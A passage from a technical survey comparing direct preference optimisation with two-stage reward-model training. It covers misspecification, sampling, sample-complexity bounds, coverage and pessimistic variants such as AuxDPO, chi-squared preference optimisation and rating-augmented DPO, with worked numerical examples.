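The theorems fit with a more general argument from the data-processing inequality, a basic result of information theory. Under this inequality, a summary computed only from a dataset cannot contain more information about the world than the dataset does. A reward model is such a summary of the preference pairs. During reinforcement learning, the reward model scores new responses from the policy, but these scores contain no new information about people's preferences because they come from the reward model.

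Fitting a reward model can also lose information. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, all equally strongly, and each pair is compared equally often, the best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three the same reward, so the reward model doesn't capture the cycle in the data.

Swamy and colleagues add that the fresh samples are not strictly necessary, because we could in principle compute the soft-optimal policy from the reward model by working backwards from the last token.

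The argument doesn't apply if people label the new responses, or if the reward model starts from a different pretrained network with its own knowledge. It also doesn't account for the computation required. A large number determines its prime factors, but finding them can take a lot of computation. A reward model could similarly make it easier to use the information already in the data.

### When the policy class is too small

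Gopalan and colleagues study DPO when the policy class cannot express the true reward. They remove every other difficulty by assuming unlimited comparisons, labels that follow the Bradley-Terry model, and exact optimisation. Let $p^*_{ij}$ be the probability that people choose response $i$ over $j$, $p^{\pi}_{ij}$ the probability that the implicit reward predicts, and $n_{ij}$ the number of times people compare the two. DPO then solves

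$$\min_{\pi} \sum_{i<j} n_{ij} \, \mathrm{KL}\big(p^*_{ij} \,\|\, p^{\pi}_{ij}\big)$$

because the average loss on each pair is this KL divergence plus a constant. In geometric terms, DPO projects the true reward onto the set of rewards that the policy class can express, weighting each pair by how often people compared it. If the true reward is in the set, the divergence can be zero for every pair and the weights don't matter. Otherwise DPO has to trade errors on some pairs against errors on others, and the weights decide the trade.

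Their example has three responses with rewards of 1, 2 and 0, a uniform reference, and a policy with a single parameter:

$$\pi_\theta \propto (e^{\theta},\; e^{-\theta},\; 1)$$

With $\beta = 1$, the implicit rewards are $\theta$, $-\theta$ and 0, up to a shared constant. No value of $\theta$ gives the true reward differences. Raising the probability of response 1 relative to response 3 necessarily lowers the probability of response 2, the best one.

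If people compare only responses 1 and 3, the choice probability is $\sigma(1)$, and DPO matches it exactly by setting $\theta = 1$. The table shows the results for this and other sets of comparisons. The last column gives the expected reward minus the KL penalty.

| Comparisons | $\theta$ | Probabilities of 1, 2 and 3 | Expected reward | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference policy) | 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
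| Only 1 and 3 | 1 | 0.67, 0.09, 0.24 | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| Only 1 and 2 | −0.50 | 0.19, 0.51, 0.31 | 1.20 | 1.12 |
| Only 2 and 3 | −2 | 0.02, 0.87, 0.12 | 1.75 | 1.09 |
| All pairs equally | −0.43 | 0.21, 0.48, 0.31 | 1.17 | 1.11 |
| Best policy in the class | −1.00 | 0.09, 0.66, 0.25 | 1.42 | 1.15 |

Training only on comparisons of 1 and 3 makes the policy worse than the reference. The best response loses probability while a worse one gains it. This differs from likelihood displacement, where the chosen and rejected responses both lose probability.

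The problem remains when the data include every pair, so it is not only that no method can learn the reward of a response that nobody compared. If people compare 1 with 3 more than about 3.6 times as often as each of the other pairs, $\theta$ is still positive and the expected reward still falls. A reward model with a separate parameter for each response would recover all the rewards from the same data, and two-stage training would then find the best policy in the class. The failure also occurs with a uniform reference, so good coverage does not prevent it.

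The harm from a small policy class depends on the problem. In the earlier case of a policy that cannot distinguish B from C, the best available policy has an objective of 0.927. DPO comes within 0.001 of this if people compare all pairs equally often, and within about 0.02 if they compare only A with C. The harm is much greater in Gopalan and colleagues' example because its single parameter ties a good response to a bad direction of change. Language models have billions of parameters, and the example does not show how often such conflicts arise in them.

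### AuxDPO

Gopalan and colleagues propose a remedy, AuxDPO, based on how two-stage training behaves with a small policy class. When $\beta$ is large, the policy stays close to the reference and the best parameters depend on the reward in a simple, linear way. Some changes to the reward then have no effect on the best policy, because the class has no way of responding to them. Write $\delta(y)$ for such a change. It satisfies

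$$\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \delta(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) = 0$$

AuxDPO adds a free score of this kind to each response's implicit reward during training. These scores account for the part of people's preferences that the policy class cannot express, so training does not have to distort the policy's probabilities to fit that part.

In the three-response example, the constraint requires responses 1 and 2 to have the same extra score. The true rewards then split exactly into two parts:

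$$(1, 2, 0) = (-0.5,\, 0.5,\, 0) + (1.5,\, 1.5,\, 0)$$

The first part is an implicit reward with $\theta = -0.5$, and the second is a set of extra scores. Together they fit every comparison perfectly, so the counts no longer matter as long as the comparisons link all three responses. When $\beta = 1$, the answer is only an approximation because the best value of $\theta$ is about −1, but it achieves an objective of 1.12 out of a possible 1.15.

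For language models, AuxDPO gives each response in the dataset its own extra score and replaces the strict constraint with a penalty. The theory applies less directly here because a dataset usually has far fewer responses than the model has parameters. A strict constraint would then force all the extra scores to zero unless the responses' gradients were linearly dependent. Any benefit therefore comes from the penalty allowing the scores to violate the constraint, or from gradients that are nearly dependent.

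Gopalan and colleagues tested the method on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects. They trained Llama 3.1 8B either on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, or on pairs of right and wrong answers from MMLU-Pro itself, then measured how often it answered correctly. DPOP in the table is another variant of DPO.

| Method | Trained on UltraFeedback | Trained on MMLU-Pro pairs |
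|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 25.4% | 25.4% |
| DPO | 27.1% | 46.6% |
| IPO | 31.7% | 47.2% |
| DPOP | 32.6% | 48.3% |
| AuxDPO | 39.3% | 52.0% |

The AuxDPO experiments measured how often three models scored the chosen response above the rejected one. AuxDPO improved on DPO in all twelve comparisons, and the gains were large, although IPO did better than AuxDPO for Llama 3.2 1B trained on UltraFeedback and tested on MMLU-Pro. The experiments did not include two-stage training, so they don't test the theory's prediction that AuxDPO gets closer to the two-stage answer.

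### Four combinations of reward and policy classes

A reward class, like a policy class, can be too small. Shi and colleagues compare the two methods with unlimited data in all four cases, where each class is either adequate or too small. They judge a policy by its expected true reward minus the KL penalty.

| | Policy class contains the soft-optimal policy | Policy class does not contain it |
|---|---|---|
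| **Reward class contains the true reward** | Both methods find the optimum | Two-stage training finds the best policy in the class; DPO may do worse |
| **Reward class does not contain it** | DPO finds the optimum; two-stage training may do worse | Either may win; they tie if the classes match |

Two-stage training does better in the three-response example, but DPO does better in the reverse situation, where the explicit reward model gives B and C the same score and the policy can set all three probabilities freely. If people compare each pair equally often, the fitted rewards of A, B and C are 0, 1.42 and 1.42. Training on these rewards gives a policy with probabilities of 0.19, 0.48 and 0.32 and an objective of 0.93. DPO does not use the faulty reward model and reaches the optimum of 1.03.

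Developers might face this situation when the reward model is much smaller than the policy, as with InstructGPT. But when both models are the same size, Shi and colleagues expect the policy class to be weaker, because the policy has to express the soft Q-function, not just the reward.

Shi and colleagues prove that when the policy class and the reward model class are both too small, either method can produce the better policy, even if one class contains the other. The larger class always fits the comparisons at least as well, but a closer fit does not always produce a better policy.

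Online DPO, which collects labels on fresh responses during training, can beat both ordinary DPO and two-stage training when the policy and reward classes match and are both too small. The projection result suggests this is because new samples change how often each pair appears, and therefore which errors the DPO loss penalises most. But Shi and colleagues also construct a problem with an adequate reward class and a small policy class where online DPO, even with a specially designed sampler, ends at the same policy as ordinary DPO and performs worse than two-stage training.

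Shi and colleagues tested the four combinations of adequate and inadequate reward and policy classes on GPT-2-large, a model with 774 million parameters, using an existing harmlessness classifier as the true reward. For the adequate reward class, two-stage training used the classifier itself. For the inadequate one, it used a reward model trained with all layers frozen except the last block and the output layer. They weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its layers. Two-stage training outperformed DPO with the good reward model and the weakened policy. DPO did better with the weak reward model, whether the policy was full or weakened. When both were weakened, Shi and colleagues attribute DPO's advantage to how weak the reward model was.

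When neither the policy model nor the reward model was weakened, two-stage training began to outperform online DPO as the rewards were scaled up, even though the two methods have the same optimum in theory. Shi and colleagues expected this because online DPO's updates near the optimum approximate those that would raise the objective directly, but the approximation gets worse as rewards grow.

The results match the predictions, but they come from a small, old model. The experiments compared two-stage training with online DPO, so they do not directly test the claims about training on a fixed dataset. Freezing layers restricts a model, but it does not prove that the model cannot represent the best policy.

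Shi and colleagues also cite the sentiment experiment from the original DPO paper as a case where a weak reward model let DPO beat PPO. This can't be the full explanation, because DPO beat PPO there even when PPO used the true reward.

### Does the optimal policy have to favour the chosen response?

The algebra behind DPO does not require the soft-optimal policy to favour every chosen response. Yang and colleagues still claim that DPO and two-stage training share an objective if and only if the policy meets this condition, and that the two methods have different optima when it does not.

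In their proof, they start from the soft-optimal policy, move some probability from the rejected response to the chosen one, and conclude that the DPO loss falls. This is correct if every label for the pair favours the same response. But in that case the loss falls whether or not their condition holds, because no finite difference in implicit reward minimises it.

If the labels vary as the Bradley-Terry model predicts, the conclusion reverses. When the rewards of two responses differ by 1, people choose the better one 73% of the time. The average loss is then 0.58 if the implicit rewards also differ by 1, and 0.66 if they differ by 2. The soft-optimal policy again minimises the loss, even if it favours the worse response. The two methods differ here because each pair has only one label, not because of the condition that Yang and colleagues propose.

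They report that Llama-3-8B-Instruct violates the condition on 45.5% of pairs in an UltraFeedback dataset with $\beta = 0.1$. This figure is hard to interpret because a long response is usually far less probable than a short one, whatever its quality. The log-probability difference between chosen and rejected responses had a standard deviation of 46.7 under the reference model, while the average shift due to the reward was only 0.2. A policy that gives a detailed answer a lower probability than a curt one may still produce detailed answers, because there are many more of them.

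Constrained preference optimisation (CPO) modifies the two-stage objective by adding a bonus for favouring chosen responses, which yields a DPO-like loss with an extra margin. On AlpacaEval 2, its length-corrected win rate was 26.6%, against 25.1% for DPO. The gap widened to 27.6% against 17.2% when the reference was deliberately degraded by fine-tuning it on the rejected responses from 20% of the data. A margin therefore seems useful when the reference is poor, but it helps by targeting a different policy from that of standard two-stage training rather than by restoring the equivalence.

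### The case for dropping the implicit reward

In *Explicit Preference Optimization*, Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025) question whether the link with two-stage training is worth preserving. The formula for the soft-optimal policy solves an unconstrained problem, but developers add constraints such as early stopping and weight decay, which keeps parameters small, so the resulting policy no longer solves it. Two-stage training uses similar constraints, so this objection weakens the claim of exact equivalence without favouring either method.

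Their main criticism concerns prompts on which the reference is already good. They define the ideal policy as the one whose probabilities reproduce people's choices directly:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{\pi(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi(y_1 \mid x) + \pi(y_2 \mid x)}$$

For three responses with rewards of 0, 1 and 2, the ideal policy has probabilities of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. If the reference policy already has these probabilities, DPO with $\beta = 1$ changes them to 0.02, 0.12 and 0.87. Hu and colleagues prove that DPO, IPO and a broad family of similar losses cannot improve the policy on prompts where the reference does badly without moving it away from the ideal on prompts where the reference does well. As $\beta$ approaches zero, DPO and IPO approach a policy that always gives the most preferred response, rather than the more varied ideal policy.

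Their alternative, EXPO, has two versions. The first combines a supervised loss on the preference pairs with a KL penalty on responses sampled from the reference. The supervised loss is $\log(1 + \pi(y^- \mid x)/\pi(y^+ \mid x))$, which is DPO's loss with $\beta = 1$ and no reference. Swamy and colleagues use the same loss in their first theorem. The second version trains the policy's predicted choice probability towards a weighted average of the reference's prediction and the human label. If the reference is already ideal for a prompt, neither version changes it.

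In a test with three responses and ideal probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, only EXPO converged to the ideal policy when the penalty was weak. Hu and colleagues also trained Pythia 2.8B on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, and GPT-4 judged both versions of EXPO better than DPO and IPO.

The criticism is about the KL-penalised objective. Two-stage training with a perfect reward model would also change 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67 to 0.02, 0.12 and 0.87, which is the soft-optimal policy. Whether this is a fault depends on what the model is for. Matching the spread of human preferences makes sense when people's tastes differ, but a developer who wants correct answers would rather the model did not give the worst response 9% of the time.

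### Preferences that no reward can explain

The projection result and the comparison of the four combinations both assume that people's choices follow some reward, but the choices of a group often don't. Suppose three labellers rank the responses A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. These preferences are intransitive, and no Bradley-Terry reward can reproduce them, because A would need a higher reward than B, B than C, and C than A. Swamy and colleagues suggest replacing the reward model with a model that compares two responses directly.

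If the Bradley-Terry model holds and the classes are large enough, DPO's optimum doesn't depend on how developers sampled the pairs. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, examine what happens without this assumption. They focus on IPO, whose optimum has a simple formula. If developers draw both responses in each pair from a distribution $\mu$, the optimum satisfies

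$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \exp\left(\frac{1}{\beta} \sum_{y'} \mu(y' \mid x)\, P(y \succ y' \mid x)\right)$$

The sum is the response's average win rate against responses drawn from $\mu$. In the cyclic example, sampling all three equally often gives each a win rate of 0.5, and the policy stays at the reference. If A makes up 60% of the samples and B and C 20% each, the win rates become 0.50 for A, 0.43 for B and 0.57 for C. With a uniform reference and $\beta = 0.1$, IPO gives C a probability of 0.56, because C usually beats A and now faces A most of the time.

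The effect on DPO is stronger. The best Bradley-Terry fit to the same comparisons gives A, B and C rewards of 0, −0.27 and 0.27, and the resulting policy produces C 93% of the time. Two-stage training with an equally flexible reward model would reach the same policy, but that policy depends on the sampling. If developers had sampled C most often instead, both methods would have favoured B.

The sampling distribution can affect which response IPO favours even when the preferences contain no cycle. Suppose that people prefer A to B 51% of the time, A to C 51% of the time, and B to C 90% of the time. A beats both other responses, but with equal sampling its average win rate is 0.51 and B's is 0.63, so IPO favours B. IPO favours A only if C makes up less than 2.5% of the samples. Chen and colleagues prove that no fixed sampling distribution makes IPO rank the winner, meaning the response that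 beats every other, first for all possible preferences. For any given set of preferences with a winner, some distribution does, but choosing it requires knowing something about the preferences in advance.

Repeated training can make the problem worse, because each new policy supplies the responses for the next round. Chen and colleagues show that cyclic preferences can make the policy oscillate forever. With the example's two-to-one preferences, responses sampled only from the current policy, and a fixed uniform reference, the policy oscillates when $\beta$ is below about 0.096. If developers instead update the reference to an equally weighted geometric average of the current policy and the original reference, the threshold rises to 0.111, so training at $\beta = 0.1$ changes from stable to unstable.

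They simulated this process with HelpSteer, a dataset in which people scored responses on several qualities. Oscillations grew with weaker penalties and faster-moving references, as predicted. However, they created the cycles by choosing a random quality for each comparison, so they might compare one pair on correctness and the next on brevity. Only 118 of the 5,042 sets of preferences they kept were cyclic. Because the cycles were created this way, we can't infer much from this figure about how often real labellers disagree in cycles.

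## How many comparisons each route needs

With unlimited comparisons and adequate model classes, DPO and two-stage training produce the same policy. Real datasets are finite, so chance patterns in the labels distort both the explicit and the implicit reward. One method may therefore need more comparisons than the other to reach the same accuracy. Theoretical work usually gives a rate, which is a formula for how the error shrinks as the number of comparisons $n$ grows. Rates leave out constant factors, so sample sizes computed from them are useful for comparing methods but not for planning a dataset.

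### When the two methods need the same number

Suppose that $\psi(y)$ is a list of $d$ features of a whole response and that the true reward is a weighted sum of them, $\beta\,\theta^* \cdot \psi(y)$. Suppose also that the policy class has the matching form

$$\pi_\theta(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y) \exp\big(\theta \cdot \psi(y)\big)$$

The implicit reward of such a policy is $\beta\,\theta \cdot \psi(y)$ minus a constant that cancels in comparisons. Fitting the reward model and fitting the policy are therefore the same logistic regression, with the same best weights and, as Shi and colleagues note, the same sample complexity.

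They measure accuracy by the average squared error in the reward differences of the pairs in the data:

$$E = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \Big[ \big(r^*(y_i^+) - r^*(y_i^-)\big) - \big(\hat r(y_i^+) - \hat r(y_i^-)\big) \Big]^2$$

Maximum likelihood reduces $E$ to the order of $d/n$, where $d$ is the number of features and $n$ is the number of comparisons. A model the size of LLaMA 7B has 4,096 features, so it takes about 410,000 comparisons to reach an $E$ of 0.01, which means a typical error of 0.1 in a reward difference.

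The actual number of comparisons needed is higher. In Liu, Shi and Sun's formula, the information a comparison provides about the weights grows with the difference between the two responses' features and is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability that people choose the first response. Because $p(1-p)$ is at most 0.25, the large-sample error is at least $4d/n$. Pairs with a nearly certain outcome provide much less information.

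A small error in the reward makes the policy only slightly worse. The KL-penalised objective falls short of its maximum by $\beta$ times the KL divergence of the learned policy from the soft-optimal one. For small errors, this shortfall is roughly the variance of the reward error divided by $2\beta$. In the example with responses A, B and C, overrating C by 0.1 lowers the objective by 0.0012, and overrating it by 0.2 lowers it by 0.0049.

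### Bounds in terms of reward and policy dimension

Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, made the first systematic comparison of this kind. They let the reward use $d_R$ features and the policy $d_P$, assumed that both classes contained the right answer, and measured how far each method's expected reward falls below the best possible. Leaving aside a term caused by the KL penalty, the shortfall has the order of

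$$\sqrt{\frac{d_R}{n}} \;\text{ for two-stage training}, \qquad \frac{d_P}{\beta n} \;\text{ for DPO}$$

Each expression also has a coverage factor, which is large if the pairs rarely differ in some combination of features. The bound for DPO holds only if $n$ is large enough.

If both dimensions are 4,096 and $\beta = 0.1$, the bounds at 100,000 comparisons are 0.20 for two-stage training and 0.41 for DPO. They are equal at about 410,000 comparisons, and at a million they are 0.064 and 0.041 respectively. Nika and colleagues conclude that two-stage training does better when data are scarce or the reward has fewer dimensions than the policy, and that DPO can overtake it when data are plentiful. Developers can also tune $\beta$. The best value for DPO is of order $\sqrt{d_P/n}$, which gives a shortfall of the same order, so the two methods' bounds then differ only in their dimensions. This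 difference cannot favour DPO here, because DPO's guarantee assumes that the policy's features can express every reward that the reward model can.

When the two models share their features, both methods return the same policy for the same $\beta$, so neither can learn faster, even though their bounds depend differently on $n$. The bounds differ because the one for two-stage training holds even as $\beta$ approaches zero, while the one for DPO improves with a larger $\beta$. Two-stage training would benefit from a larger $\beta$ in the same way.

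Shi and colleagues revised the comparison by measuring the shortfall in the KL-penalised objective, which both methods are designed to maximise. The unpenalised measure adds a bias that neither method can avoid. They also show that sample complexity can differ even when the dimensions are equal, because a reward may depend on only a few of its features while the corresponding policy depends on all of them.

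### A reward with few features and a policy with many

Language models normalise at every token, rather than scoring each whole response and normalising over all responses. Shi and colleagues therefore give both the reward model and the policy a list of weights for each position. The reward model adds up the tokens' scores, while the policy uses the scores to adjust the reference model's probabilities for the next token.

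In their task a response has two tokens, $a$ and $b$, and the reward is

$$r^*(a,b) = \beta\, w \cdot \psi(a) + \beta\, \psi_1(a,b), \qquad \psi_1(a,b) = \psi_1(b) + v \cdot \psi(a)$$

Here $\psi(a)$ lists $d$ features of the first token, and $w$ is sparse, with only $k$ of its $d$ weights nonzero. The term $\psi_1(a,b)$ is a single feature of the second token, but it also depends on the first token through $v$, whose weights are mostly nonzero. The theorem fixes the second token's weights at their correct values for both methods, so each must learn only the first token's weights.

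For the reward model, these weights are $w$. The policy's weights must also reflect the soft value of the prefix, because the second token adds to the reward. If the reference chooses the second token in the same way after every first token, the soft value divided by $\beta$ is

$$\log \mathbb{E}_{b \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\exp\big(\psi_1(b) + v \cdot \psi(a)\big)\big] = v \cdot \psi(a) + \text{constant}$$

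and the policy has to learn $w + v$. With four features, for example, $w$ might be (2, 0, 0, 0) and $v$ might be (0.5, −1, 0.3, 0.8). The reward model then has one weight to find, while the policy has four: 2.5, −1, 0.3 and 0.8.

Shi and colleagues show that when the reward is sparse, an estimator that picks the best-fitting set of at most $k$ features reduces $E$ to the order of $k \log d / n$. The factor $\log d$ arises because the relevant features are not known in advance. For DPO, ordinary maximum likelihood achieves $d/n$, and they prove that no estimator of the policy's weights can improve on this order in the worst case.

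Trying every set of features is impractical because there are about $10^{54}$ ways to choose 20 features from 4,096. The usual substitute is L1 regularisation, which penalises the sum of the weights' absolute values. This sets many weights to zero and is easy to compute, but it guarantees only a rate of $\sqrt{k \log d / n}$. The table shows how many comparisons each rate requires for an $E$ of 0.01 when $d = 4{,}096$, ignoring constants.

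| Features the reward uses | Reward model, best set of features | Reward model, L1 | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (0.5%) | 17,000 | 1.7 million | 410,000 |
| 172 (4.2%) | 143,000 | 14 million | 410,000 |
| 307 (7.5%) | 255,000 | 26 million | 410,000 |

With 20 features, DPO needs about 25 times as many comparisons as the best-set estimator. But Shi and colleagues' evidence for sparse rewards comes from a 2025 study by Yao and colleagues, in which an effective reward model on frozen features used between 4.2% and 7.5% of them. DPO needs only 2.9 times as many comparisons at 4.2%, and 1.6 times as many at 7.5%.

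The L1 guarantee is worse than DPO's rate in every row. It is better only below about 100,000 comparisons when $k = 20$, but the lower bound for DPO applies only when $n$ is at least of the order of $d^2 \log d$, which is about 140 million. These results therefore do not prove that the practical estimator beats DPO at any sample size. It may still do so, since its guarantee is only an upper limit on the error.

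Shi and colleagues also compare the final policies. With the best-set estimator, the shortfall of two-stage training is at most of the order of $\sqrt{kd \log d / n}$, while DPO's can be as large as $d^2/n$ for an unfavourable vocabulary and reference. The two-stage shortfall is smaller only if $n$ is below $d^3/(k \log d)$, and the DPO result again requires $n$ above $d^2 \log d$. For $k = 20$, both conditions hold only between about 140 million and 410 million comparisons. For $k$ above about 59, or 1.4% of the features, they never hold together. The constants could change these limits, but the theorem clearly doesn't establish which method is better for datasets of ordinary size.

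### Is the task too convenient?

The task was clearly built to produce this result. Every response in its dataset repeats one token twice, and the feature $\psi_1$ contains $v$ to destroy the sparsity. The proof also does not directly cover three or more tokens. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the parameterisation is specific and the estimators are tailored, but argue that the underlying problem is general because every policy has to learn the soft Q-function.

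The soft Q-function can also be simpler than the reward. If the first token's reward weights are $w - v$ instead of $w$, the reward model has many weights to learn, while the policy's weights are $w - v + v = w$, which is sparse. As Shi and colleagues acknowledge, the argument therefore relies on the assumption that real rewards are simple when scored token by token.

The lower bound also assumes that a DPO learner does not know $v$, although anyone with the second token's features and the reference policy could compute it. A learner that knew $v$ could look for policy weights that differ from it in only $k$ places, and would achieve the same rate as the reward model. This agrees with the earlier argument that a reward model cannot add information about people's preferences. The reward model's advantage in this task is that sparsity is easy to impose on the reward. Imposing the equivalent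 condition on the policy requires averaging over everything the reference policy might generate next, which is simple for two tokens but infeasible for long responses.

Shi and colleagues also ran an experiment on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for which response is better and which is safer. They trained a fine-tuned GPT-2-large on 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, either with DPO or as an explicit reward model. All models reached at least 85% accuracy on their training data. As the number of comparisons fell, the explicit reward models did better than the implicit ones for both kinds of label.

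This supports the claim that explicit reward models need less data, but not the proposed reason. Neither method used a sparsity constraint, and nobody measured whether the true reward was sparse. For GPT-2-large, which has 1,280 features, the lower bound would be about 12 million comparisons. The explicit models may have done better for reasons unrelated to the theorem, such as differences in how the two kinds of model generalise.

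### Coverage and the policies DPO might return

A small $E$ means that the rewards are accurate for pairs like those in the data, but the trained policy may write other responses. The concentrability coefficient measures how far a policy's responses differ from the data:

$$C^{\pi} = \sum_y \frac{\pi(y)^2}{\pi_{\text{data}}(y)}$$

The coefficient equals one if the policy matches the distribution that produced the data, $\pi_{\text{data}}$, and is large if the policy often produces responses that are rare in the data. If the data in the example with A, B and C come from the reference, the soft-optimal policy has a coefficient of 1.75, and a policy that always answers C has a coefficient of 5.

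Viano and colleagues quote the known guarantee for offline DPO. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, its shortfall is at most of the order of

$$\sqrt{C^{\max} \cdot \frac{R^2 e^{4R} \log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $R$ is the largest possible reward, $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies in the class and $C^{\max}$ is the largest coefficient of any of them. It is not enough for the data to cover the responses of the best policy. They must cover those of every policy in the class, because DPO could return any policy that fits the comparisons.

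A small example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose the reference gives A and B a probability of almost 0.5 each, and C, which is gibberish, a probability of one in a million. The rewards of A, B and C are 1, 0 and 0, and $\beta = 0.1$. The data contain unlimited comparisons of A with B and none with C. The DPO loss then depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of A and B, so a policy that almost never produces C and one that produces it 99% of the time have equally low loss if both have the right ratio. The first policy has an objective of 0.93 and the second −1.35. The second policy's objective would fall without limit as C became rarer under the reference.

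Two-stage training also learns nothing about C from these data, and the reward model might wrongly give C a reward of 1, the same as A. But reinforcement learning samples from the policy during training and applies the KL penalty to those samples. Since C is 500,000 times rarer than A under the reference, the best policy for this faulty reward produces C only about twice in a million responses. This protection needs no new labels, but it works only if the reward model's errors are limited. If C had a learned reward of 3, the policy would produce it 99.9% of the time.

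Online DPO relies on new labels instead, so people can reject C once the policy starts to write it. Shi and colleagues cite *The Importance of Online Data* (Song et al., 2024) for the result that online DPO needs milder coverage conditions than offline DPO.

### What pessimism guarantees

Offline methods can also be pessimistic, which means they avoid responses whose rewards are uncertain. Let $\varepsilon$ be the typical error of the learned reward on the data, after subtracting the average error. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality implies that the error in a policy's estimated expected reward is at most $\varepsilon\sqrt{C^{\pi}}$. A penalty on $C^{\pi}$ therefore discourages policies whose estimated reward might be badly wrong.

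The chi-squared penalty does this, since it equals $(C^{\pi} - 1)/2$ when the data come from the reference. Suppose that we maximise the learned reward minus $\beta$ times this penalty. Compared with any other policy $\pi^\circ$, the result loses at most

$$\frac{\beta}{2} C^{\pi^\circ} + \varepsilon \sqrt{C^{\pi^\circ}} + \frac{\varepsilon^2}{2\beta}$$

in true expected reward. With $\beta = \varepsilon/\sqrt{C^{\pi^\circ}}$, this is $2\varepsilon\sqrt{C^{\pi^\circ}}$. The bound contains the coverage of the one policy we want to match, and the worst policy in the class no longer matters.

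Huang and colleagues turned this idea into chi-squared preference optimisation in 2024. They combine the chi-squared and KL penalties, which changes the implicit reward from $\beta \log u$ to $\beta(u + \log u)$. Here $u$ is the trained policy's probability for a response divided by the reference policy's. The rest of the DPO loss stays the same.

The difference matters most for rare responses. Suppose the reference policy writes some response once in a thousand, and noise in a small dataset makes its estimated reward 1 higher than that of any other response. With $\beta = 0.1$, DPO's target policy writes this response 96% of the time, while the target policy with the combined penalty writes it 0.9% of the time. But the combined penalty keeps the response just as rare if it really is better. A policy that always writes it has a coefficient of 1,000, so the guarantee for matching that policy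 is weak.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LatentCP-DPO*, apply pessimism to uncertain labels. They train a first policy with DPO on part of the labelled data and use the rest to measure how reliable its predictions are. They then use conformal prediction to construct a set of plausible labels for each new pair, so that the set contains the true label with a chosen probability. If only one label is plausible, they train towards a preference probability somewhat below one, such as 90%, and if both are, towards equal implicit rewards. Unlike the ordinary DPO loss, the resulting loss reaches its minimum at a finite difference in implicit rewards even when every label for a pair agrees.

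The new pairs need no labels. Part of the shortfall shrinks in proportion to $d/n$, where $n$ is the number of these unlabelled pairs. Liu and colleagues prove that another part can remain however large $n$ is, because the uncertainty about the labels persists. Their bound also includes a coverage coefficient defined by the worst case over the whole policy class, so the method, unlike the chi-squared penalty, does not relax DPO's coverage requirement.

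In the main experiment, Qwen3-8B was trained on rankings of six responses. The new method's gains were modest for a three-stage procedure. It ordered 66.6% of pairs correctly, against 66.5% for DPO, and its sets of plausible rankings were 2.8% smaller on average.

Liu, Shi and Sun describe doubly robust preference optimisation, which estimates both the preference probabilities and the reference policy. With enough data, it finds the right answer if either estimate is correct. Its shortfall depends on the product of the two errors, so two errors of 0.1 contribute about 0.01.

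### Adding ratings to the comparisons

The factor $e^{4R}$ in DPO's guarantee is about 55 when the largest reward is 1 and about 163,000 when it is 3. The bound may be loose, but large reward differences do make learning harder. When one response is much better, people nearly always choose it, so the label gives little information about how much better it is. The factor $p(1-p)$ falls from 0.25 for equal rewards to 0.045 for a difference of 3 and 0.0066 for a difference of 5.

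Numerical ratings don't have this weakness. If a rating gap equals the true reward difference plus random error with a standard deviation of 2, its information is 0.25 whatever the difference. For a difference of 5, one rating gap carries as much information as about 38 preference labels. Viano and colleagues prove that accurate rating gaps remove the exponential dependence on the reward range found in all known methods that use only preferences. The benefit remains even with some error in the ratings, which they measure by the average squared error of the gaps on the data.

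They obtain the first of their methods, ratings DPO (RDPO), by adding the rating to the reward in the KL-penalised objective. Write $h$ for the chosen response's log-ratio minus the rejected one's, and $g$ for the rating gap. The loss for a pair is

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta h - \frac{\beta}{\beta_1} g\right)$$

where a smaller $\beta_1$ gives the ratings more weight. A large rating gap raises the value of $h$ at which the loss becomes small, so training separates the two responses further.

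RDPO also changes the target policy. If the ratings equal the true rewards, adding them has the same effect as lowering $\beta$. In the example with A, B and C, setting $\beta = \beta_1 = 1$ changes the ideal probabilities from 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53 to 0.04, 0.16 and 0.80. Comparing RDPO with DPO at the same $\beta$ therefore mixes the value of the extra information with the effect of a weaker penalty.

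The second method, maximum-likelihood RDPO, adds a squared penalty, $(g - \beta h)^2/(2V)$, to the DPO loss, where $V$ is the variance of the rating error. The penalty keeps the original target when the ratings are accurate. Because the DPO loss and the penalty are separate terms, developers can use ratings for some pairs and preference labels for others. The derivation assumes that rating errors are normally distributed and independent of the preference labels.

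These two methods did best in the experiments, with RDPO first, and both also beat a method that used only ratings. Viano and colleagues tried five values of $\beta_1$ and of $V$ on Zephyr-7B and used the best ones for the other two models, so the settings transferred reasonably well.

Independence is harder to justify in practice. Viano and colleagues cite UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 rated, as an example of a dataset whose ratings are probably accurate. In its commonly used paired version, the same ratings determine the chosen response, so the preference label adds nothing to the rating gap and a mistake by GPT-4 affects both.

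## Whether a simpler reward explains the advantage of two-stage training

Theory does not settle whether DPO needs more comparisons than two-stage training on datasets of ordinary size. In experiments, Swamy and colleagues found that two-stage training performs better even when both methods start from the same model and use the same preference pairs. They examined five explanations for this and found each one incomplete. They then proposed that the reward behind people's preferences is a simpler function than the policy that maximises it, and that only two-stage training benefits from this.

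The proposal relies on a generation-verification gap, which exists when judging a response is simpler to learn than producing a good one. In Sudoku, for example, almost anyone can check a completed grid, but filling one in takes skill. In two-stage training, the reward model is the verifier and the policy is the generator.

### The same data by two routes

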